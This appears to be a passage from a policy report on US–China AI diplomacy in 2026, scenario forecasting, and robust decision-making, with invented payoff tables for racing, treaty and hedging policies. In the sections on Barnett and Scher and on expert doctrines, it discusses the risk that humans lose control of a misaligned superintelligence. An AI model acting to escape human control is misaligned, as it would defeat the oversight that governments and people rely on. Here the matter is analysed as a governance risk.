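Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in late September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the visit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The promise of talks dates from May, but the channel dates from September. This time the two governments' texts nearly matched. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to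 AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) added that the two sides would speed up work on military crisis communications, but that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

By 11 November, Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Eight days later, Trump and Xi met again at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. After returning home, Bessent said that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent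 says* (2026).

Trump and Xi's reported pledge to keep humans in charge of military AI would go further than the statement Xi made with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. A commander takes part in the decision whether approving a list of targets in a few seconds or spending an hour on each one. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on AI safety, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" deserves little weight until one of the governments publishes the guardrails.

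Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new limits, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington among the threats to the improvement in relations. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Trump and Xi holding hands and briefly hugging while their governments still disagreed over chips and export controls.

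On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. So far the compact is only a British proposal. The United States and China both belong to the G20, and if both signed, the last signpost in the table would be met. If the independent checks reached frontier data centres in both countries, the signpost on verification would also be met.

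| Signpost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips delivered, no new limits | Not met: Washington added limits in November |
| Regular talks that survive quarrels | Partly met: talks have begun, and the leaders met despite the new limits |
| Pressure on shipping to Taiwan | Not met |
| One published text with defined terms | Not met: there is a pledge, but no definition of human involvement |
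| Outside checks in both countries | Not met |
| Membership across the divide | Not met: Britain has proposed a compact |

The clearest conflict is between the chip limits and the talks. The chip limits are probably better evidence of what Washington is prepared to do, because they cost American companies more in lost sales. But the leaders have also met three times in seven months, which is hard to dismiss. The signs conflict less when the analyst places them on the hostility scale instead of asking whether the two powers are friends. Governments that bar the best chips and hold regular talks fit point 2, managed competition. The November limits may still move the export column towards point 3.

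Leaders have made agreements on cooperation, but no institution yet exists that could carry them out. The incident channel is a real addition, but it meets none of the signposts, which require more than a means of communication. It will first be tested when a government has to report an incident that embarrasses it.

In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in the first talks among the three. This meeting doesn't fit on either axis. The Associated Press wrote in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) that it could be a turning point in history or a photo opportunity soon forgotten. Scenario writers who assume two great powers should at least record it.

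### Looking back at older scenarios

*Global Governance 2025*, produced by American and European officials, looked fifteen years ahead, a period that has now ended. It judged its first scenario, in which the world barely keeps afloat, the most likely over the following several years. It rated a concert of powers less likely in the near term, and its fourth scenario, in which conflict blocks any reform of global institutions, among the least likely.

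Much of that last scenario has happened. The two countries began a tariff war in 2018, and the WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. The officials were less accurate about the causes. They imagined that frustrated middle classes in emerging powers, especially China, would drive nationalism, and that a nuclear arms race in the Middle East would add to the damage.

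The officials' forecast is still hard to call wrong. Their phrase "most likely over the next several years" covers only the start of the period, and they warned that the muddling-through could not last. Both judgements hold if the world followed their first scenario until about 2017 and then moved towards their fourth. They also wrote that crises that were not overwhelming might spur reform. COVID-19 was a fair test of this. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it came more than five years after the outbreak began and without the United States.

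Their "over-the-horizon" issues were migration, the Arctic and biotechnology, but not AI. Scenarios can describe relations between the powers reasonably well and still miss what the powers will compete over.

In *Which Future Are We Living In?* (2022), Paul Raskin reviews six scenarios for the century that he and his colleagues had published twenty years earlier: Market Forces, Policy Reform, Fortress World, Breakdown, Eco-communalism and New Paradigm. He judges that Market Forces is weaker but still dominant, and that Policy Reform and the two dark scenarios, Fortress World and Breakdown, have gained ground. In his view, the hopeful scenarios have lost ground because the global citizens' movement they depend on has not appeared.

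Raskin describes the world of 2022 as a mixture of all six scenarios, as he did the world of 2002. He is candid in the review about his disappointment. But if the present always contains some of every scenario, no event can count against any of them, and Raskin offers no measurements of how the mixture changed. The project published 24 replies, 12 under the heading "Facing Dark Times" and 12 under "Highlighting Bright Spots". The split shows how easily informed people can interpret the same twenty years in opposite ways, though it is not a poll, because the editors chose the headings.

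Scenarios are rarely checked systematically against events, and most such checks need numbers. Gaya Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, compared four scenarios from a well-known computer model of population, resources and pollution with recorded data. Two fitted best, neither of which had fitted best in earlier comparisons. The most hopeful scenario fitted worst, but the differences were often small even after decades of data, because the four diverge mainly after 2020. AI scenarios for 2040 may have the same problem. A world heading for a verified treaty and one heading for a stand-off could look alike until about 2030, so signposts have to concern things that differ early.

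Forecasts with stated probabilities are easier to check in large numbers. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them generally good and, if anything, too cautious. They could score the forecasts only because the analysts had made clear claims about events and given each a probability.

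### When a scenario has failed

A scenario that does not happen has not necessarily failed. At most one scenario in a set can come true in full, and usually none does.

The set of scenarios fails as a whole if none of them describes what actually happens on a question the set was meant to cover. Suppose that in 2032 the United States and China are close to war and are also inspecting each other's data centres under a treaty. Readers who relied on the RAND, Brussels and British scenarios would have had no warning of this combination. Missing an event outside the set's subject, such as a new disease, would be a much weaker reason to criticise it.

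Events can also disprove a premise that every scenario in a set shares. If all the scenarios assume that only two countries can build frontier AI, and a third does so, the team has to revise them all, even those that have otherwise matched events.

A scenario's causal claims can be tested before its end date. In several AI scenarios, a serious accident leads the great powers to agree on a common limit. If a serious accident happens and the powers have not even begun to negotiate two years later, that counts against the claim. It does not refute the claim, because the writers may have meant a worse accident, so they should state in advance how bad the accident has to be and how long governments have to respond.

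A single result cannot show which of two forecasters has better judgement, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Suppose one analyst gives a verified US–China limit by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 30%. The Brier score, a common measure of error, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If there is no such limit by 2030, the first analyst scores 0.1² = 0.01 and the second 0.3² = 0.09. If there is one, they score 0.81 and 0.49, and the second analyst looks better. If both analysts also gave yearly probabilities for each of the six signposts, they would have 24 more results to compare by the end of 2030.

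## Testing policies across the scenarios

Governments have to choose AI policies while several futures are still possible. A finished set of scenarios lets them compare those policies. A planner imagines each policy in force in every scenario and records how well it does. The aim is to find policies that do tolerably in all the scenarios, which analysts call robust, or that leave room to change course later.

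This approach is called robust decision-making. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as to improve decisions rather than predictions. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes using it for frontier AI. The paper argues that without it, people either cannot agree on their assumptions and do nothing, or become overconfident in a plan that fails when events turn out differently.

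### Expected value and greatest regret

Suppose a great power could race to the frontier, slow its own laboratories and seek a treaty, or hedge by developing AI at a moderate pace while training inspectors and keeping talks open. The table gives invented scores for each of these three policies in the four quadrants formed by rivalry and institutions. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Intense rivalry, weak institutions | Intense rivalry, strong institutions | Mild rivalry, weak institutions | Mild rivalry, strong institutions | Greatest regret |
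|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Seeking a treaty | 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Hedging | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

Regret is the gap between a policy's score in a quadrant and the best score any policy gets there. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) expresses this as "how much better could we have done?" Racing has its greatest regret, 7, when rivalry is mild and institutions are strong, because it scores 2 where a treaty would have scored 9. Seeking a treaty has its greatest regret, 5, when rivals are hostile and institutions are weak, because it scores 1 where the best policy scores 6. Hedging is never more than 3 points below the best score, so a planner who wants to minimize the greatest regret would hedge.

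To calculate a policy's expected value, the planner also uses probabilities, multiplying each score by the probability of its quadrant and adding the results. In the earlier illustration, the quadrants had probabilities of 0.49, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09 if rivalry and institutions were independent, so racing has an expected value of (0.49 × 6) + (0.21 × 3) + (0.21 × 4) + (0.09 × 2) = 4.59. If intense rivalry makes strong institutions less likely, the probabilities become 0.595, 0.105, 0.105 and 0.195.

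| Policy | Expected value if the axes are independent | Expected value if they are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Seeking a treaty | 4.03 | 3.72 |
| Hedging | 4.62 | 4.41 |

Hedging has a slightly higher expected score than racing if the axes are independent, but racing has the higher one if they are correlated. The correlation lowers the probability of each mixed quadrant by 0.105 and raises that of each other quadrant by the same amount. Hedging's scores total 12 in the mixed quadrants and 10 in the other two, so its expected score falls. Racing's total 7 and 8, so its expected score rises. Two planners could therefore agree on every score, and on the overall chances of intense rivalry and strong institutions, but choose different policies because they disagree about how rivalry and institutions are linked.

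With these scores, the choice switches when strong institutions have a 29% chance under intense rivalry. If rivalry and institutional strength are independent, that chance is 30%, so even a slight link between intense rivalry and weak institutions favours racing. The result is just as sensitive to the scores. If hedging scored 4 instead of 3 under intense rivalry and weak institutions, it would have the higher expected value in both cases. The table is useful for showing which numbers a planner has to defend, not as advice to race or to hedge.

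Ranking policies by greatest regret requires no probabilities, which helps when nobody trusts them, but it gives an unlikely quadrant as much weight as a likely one. The ranking also depends on which policies are compared. If a fourth policy scored 9 under intense rivalry and weak institutions and 0 everywhere else, adding it would raise the greatest regret of seeking a treaty to 8. Racing, with a greatest regret of 7, would then rank ahead of seeking a treaty, even though neither policy's scores had changed.

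Another rule, max-min, picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes it as often too conservative. Climate researchers sometimes combine methods. In the study of carbon dioxide cuts, they built 100 versions of a climate and economic model, used expected value for the uncertainties within each version, and compared policies across versions by their greatest regret. Someone planning AI policy could likewise use probabilities for chip supply, where there are data, and regret for relations between Washington and Beijing.

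### Keeping options open

A policy may be worth adopting because the government can change it later. With the correlated probabilities, a government that learned its quadrant before committing could pick the best policy each time, for an expected value of 6.80. Racing, the best policy to commit to in advance, gets 4.70. Even if switching reduced the flexible government's value by one point, to 5.80, the ability to switch would be worth more than the difference between racing and hedging. In practice, the evidence may arrive too late, and a country that waits for it may fall behind.

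*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a strategy of this kind for the United States. Its priority is to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route development takes, and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It does not aim to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it.

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful no matter when AGI arrives from those that depend on the date. The first group includes building technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict near-term safety rules make sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense if it is not. Even waiting to see requires early work, because legislators need years to prepare better unemployment insurance and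 retraining.

Preparation can also do harm, which is easy to overlook because it is spread widely. Sarma and colleagues note that badly designed rules can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, a loss that nobody will be able to count. They add that planners who cite a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

### Priorities that hold in most worlds

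Sullivan and Feldman test American policy across their eight worlds without using scores. Officials start with a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether a policy makes sense there. They then look for ways to make the worst outcomes less severe in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are unlikely. Finally, they ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong.

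Sullivan and Feldman expect these priorities to hold in most of the worlds, though their relative importance varies:

- computing power, including chips, data centres and the energy to run them
- robotics and advanced manufacturing
- a strong base of research, skilled people and industry
- managing the risks of accidents, misuse and loss of control
- the spread of American AI systems abroad
- work with allies and partners

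Because these aims are broad, they pass the test more easily. More specific policies often help in one scenario and fail in another.

| Policy | Where it fits | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Strict export controls on chips | Superintelligence is possible, hard to copy, and China is racing | Progress is limited and easy to copy, so controls may hurt American sales abroad more than they slow China |
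| A government crash programme | The same world, where an early lead could last | Superintelligence is easy to copy, so one national project gives little security |
| Open release of safe models | Progress is limited and easy to copy, so the systems that spread first matter most | A lead depends on keeping model weights secret |

The policies also differ in how easily a government can undo them. A government can cancel a crash programme or tighten an export licence, but it cannot recall a model once its weights are public. A planner unsure of the base case should therefore want stronger evidence before approving an open release.

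Two of the lasting priorities can also conflict, because risk management may slow deployment, while fast deployment helps spread American systems abroad. If a company wants to sell a powerful model overseas before testing is finished, these priorities give reasons both to approve the sale and to delay it.

### Four paths for governments

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and judge each by how well it avoids catastrophe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

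In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development and later use them to impose a worldwide halt, which might last decades. In "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. "Light-Touch" continues something like the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.

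| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, based on how they describe each path. This favours the halt, because its description assumes that countries cooperate. The table has no row for a government that stops its own laboratories and then fails to persuade its rivals, which would face different risks. In the grid of invented scores, the equivalent case is seeking a treaty under intense rivalry and weak institutions, which scores 1.

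Barnett and Scher doubt that two of the paths would last. They expect governments to abandon Light-Touch once AI affects national security. Threat of Sabotage requires each country to see a rival's progress and disrupt it before the rival gains a decisive lead. Laboratories would need enough security to keep out terrorists but not enough to keep out a foreign government, which is hard to maintain.

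They accept that there is too little political support for a halt today. For now, they ask governments to build the off switch to preserve the option. They argue that even people who do not fear misaligned AI should support this, because its monitoring would also help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They concede that an authoritarian government could abuse it, but think careful design and shared enforcement would reduce that danger.

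### The assumption behind the disagreement

The two analyses conflict most directly over a world in which superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. They think an agreement on mutual restraint is plausible but fragile. Barnett and Scher call a similar effort, the US National Project, reckless and want governments to prepare for a halt.

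The disagreement comes mainly from different assumptions about whether the winner of the race could control what it built. Barnett and Scher assume that superintelligence would probably be misaligned, so a United States victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a serious risk to manage during the competition, but still expect a lead to be valuable.

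Their framework has no axis for this question. They suggest that an axis separating beneficial from dangerous superintelligence might become useful once superintelligence is clearly within reach. If Barnett and Scher are right, starting then would be late, because governments need to build the means of stopping before they need them.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) finds the same division among experts more widely. One group expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others, and another expects humanity to lose control of it. The groups largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but the first group believes its operators will stay in control.

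The risk of disaster can change which policy scores higher. In the invented scores, racing gets 6 and hedging gets 3 under intense rivalry and weak institutions. Suppose racing gets the 6 only if the winner keeps control, and a disaster counts as −20. With a 10% chance of disaster, racing is worth (0.9 × 6) − (0.1 × 20) = 3.4, still better than hedging. At 15% it is worth 2.1, which is worse. Someone who favours racing would object to keeping hedging at 3, because a rival that went on racing could cause the same disaster.

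Feasibility also divides them, since Barnett and Scher list among their most important assumptions that a halt can be achieved and enforced. But a reader could agree with Barnett and Scher about control, doubt that any halt would hold, and still reject racing. They might prefer slower development under inspection, as in *AI 2040*.

Some policies make sense on either view. Sullivan and Feldman want the United States to protect model weights from theft where catching up is hard, and Barnett and Scher want weights secured on every path that involves powerful AI. Better verification methods would support both a halt and the restraint agreements that Sullivan and Feldman consider. Barnett and Scher also mark an emergency response plan as useful on all four of their paths.

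### Whether race scenarios cause races

A scenario might help bring about the future it describes. American officials who read that China will always race may fund a crash programme. Chinese officials may then respond with their own, which would make the scenario's assumption about China true even though it was false when the scenario appeared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this danger seriously because it finds that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

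Predictions have influenced an industry before. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed in the 1960s that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Companies then planned around the trend because they expected their competitors to keep up with it. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

There is good evidence that people use the idea of an AI race to influence policy. Transformer reports that opponents of a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models warned that the bill would let China take the lead. It also reports that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the US government's AI plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that such talk limits regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle.

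The effect may extend to China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the American plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, argues that the language of a race deepens mistrust when the two countries most need to cooperate. These accounts are informed, but they don't measure how much the language changed either government's decisions.

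Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, describe a broader version of the problem. They examined one text each from people who fear extinction, people who want faster development and critics of AI's present harms, and concluded that all three kinds of story can narrow the policies governments consider. They also cite a study of Chinese, American, French and German policy documents, which found that promises about AI lock governments in because investments require returns. Three texts are a small sample, but the finding suggests that scenarios of a halt, like scenarios of a race, can narrow debate.

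Surveys give less support to the objection. In an experiment for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race. A message urging the United States to stay ahead of China changed opinions little, while one about the danger of catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military AI spending by 27%. However, everyone, including those who read no article, first learned that leading analysts believed an arms race was beginning. The results therefore show how the framing of a race affects opinion, but not how hearing of one for the first time does.

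RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that people more familiar with AI were no more or less worried about China leading in it. RAND infers that wider attitudes to China drive the worry. Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found that most American voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, suggesting that most do not think a race rules out regulation. Neither survey studied the officials and company executives who make most of the decisions.

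China's conduct also counts against a strong version of the objection. Americans have talked of a race since 2017, but Transformer reports no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would need. Most of the evidence also concerns advertisements, lobbying and official slogans rather than scenario exercises. Such messages usually present one future as certain.

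Sullivan and Feldman reply that people who avoid scenarios still make assumptions about the future, and that hidden assumptions do more harm because nobody tests them. An official who assumes China is racing can approve a crash programme without asking what would happen if it were not. With a set of scenarios that includes both possibilities, the official has to consider that question. This is a good defence of a balanced set, but not of one in which the powers race in every scenario, or in which the race is told as a vivid story and the alternative is covered in a paragraph.

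The objection does expose a weakness in the table of policies, which assumes that a government's choice has no effect on which quadrant occurs. Racing scores best under intense rivalry and weak institutions, so a government that provoked its rival into that quadrant by racing would appear to have chosen the right policy. A planner can correct for this by giving each policy its own quadrant probabilities. With the correlated figures, seeking a treaty has an expected value of 3.72 and racing has 4.70. The two would be equal if seeking a treaty itself moved a little over 12 percentage points of probability from intense rivalry with weak institutions to mild rivalry with strong ones.
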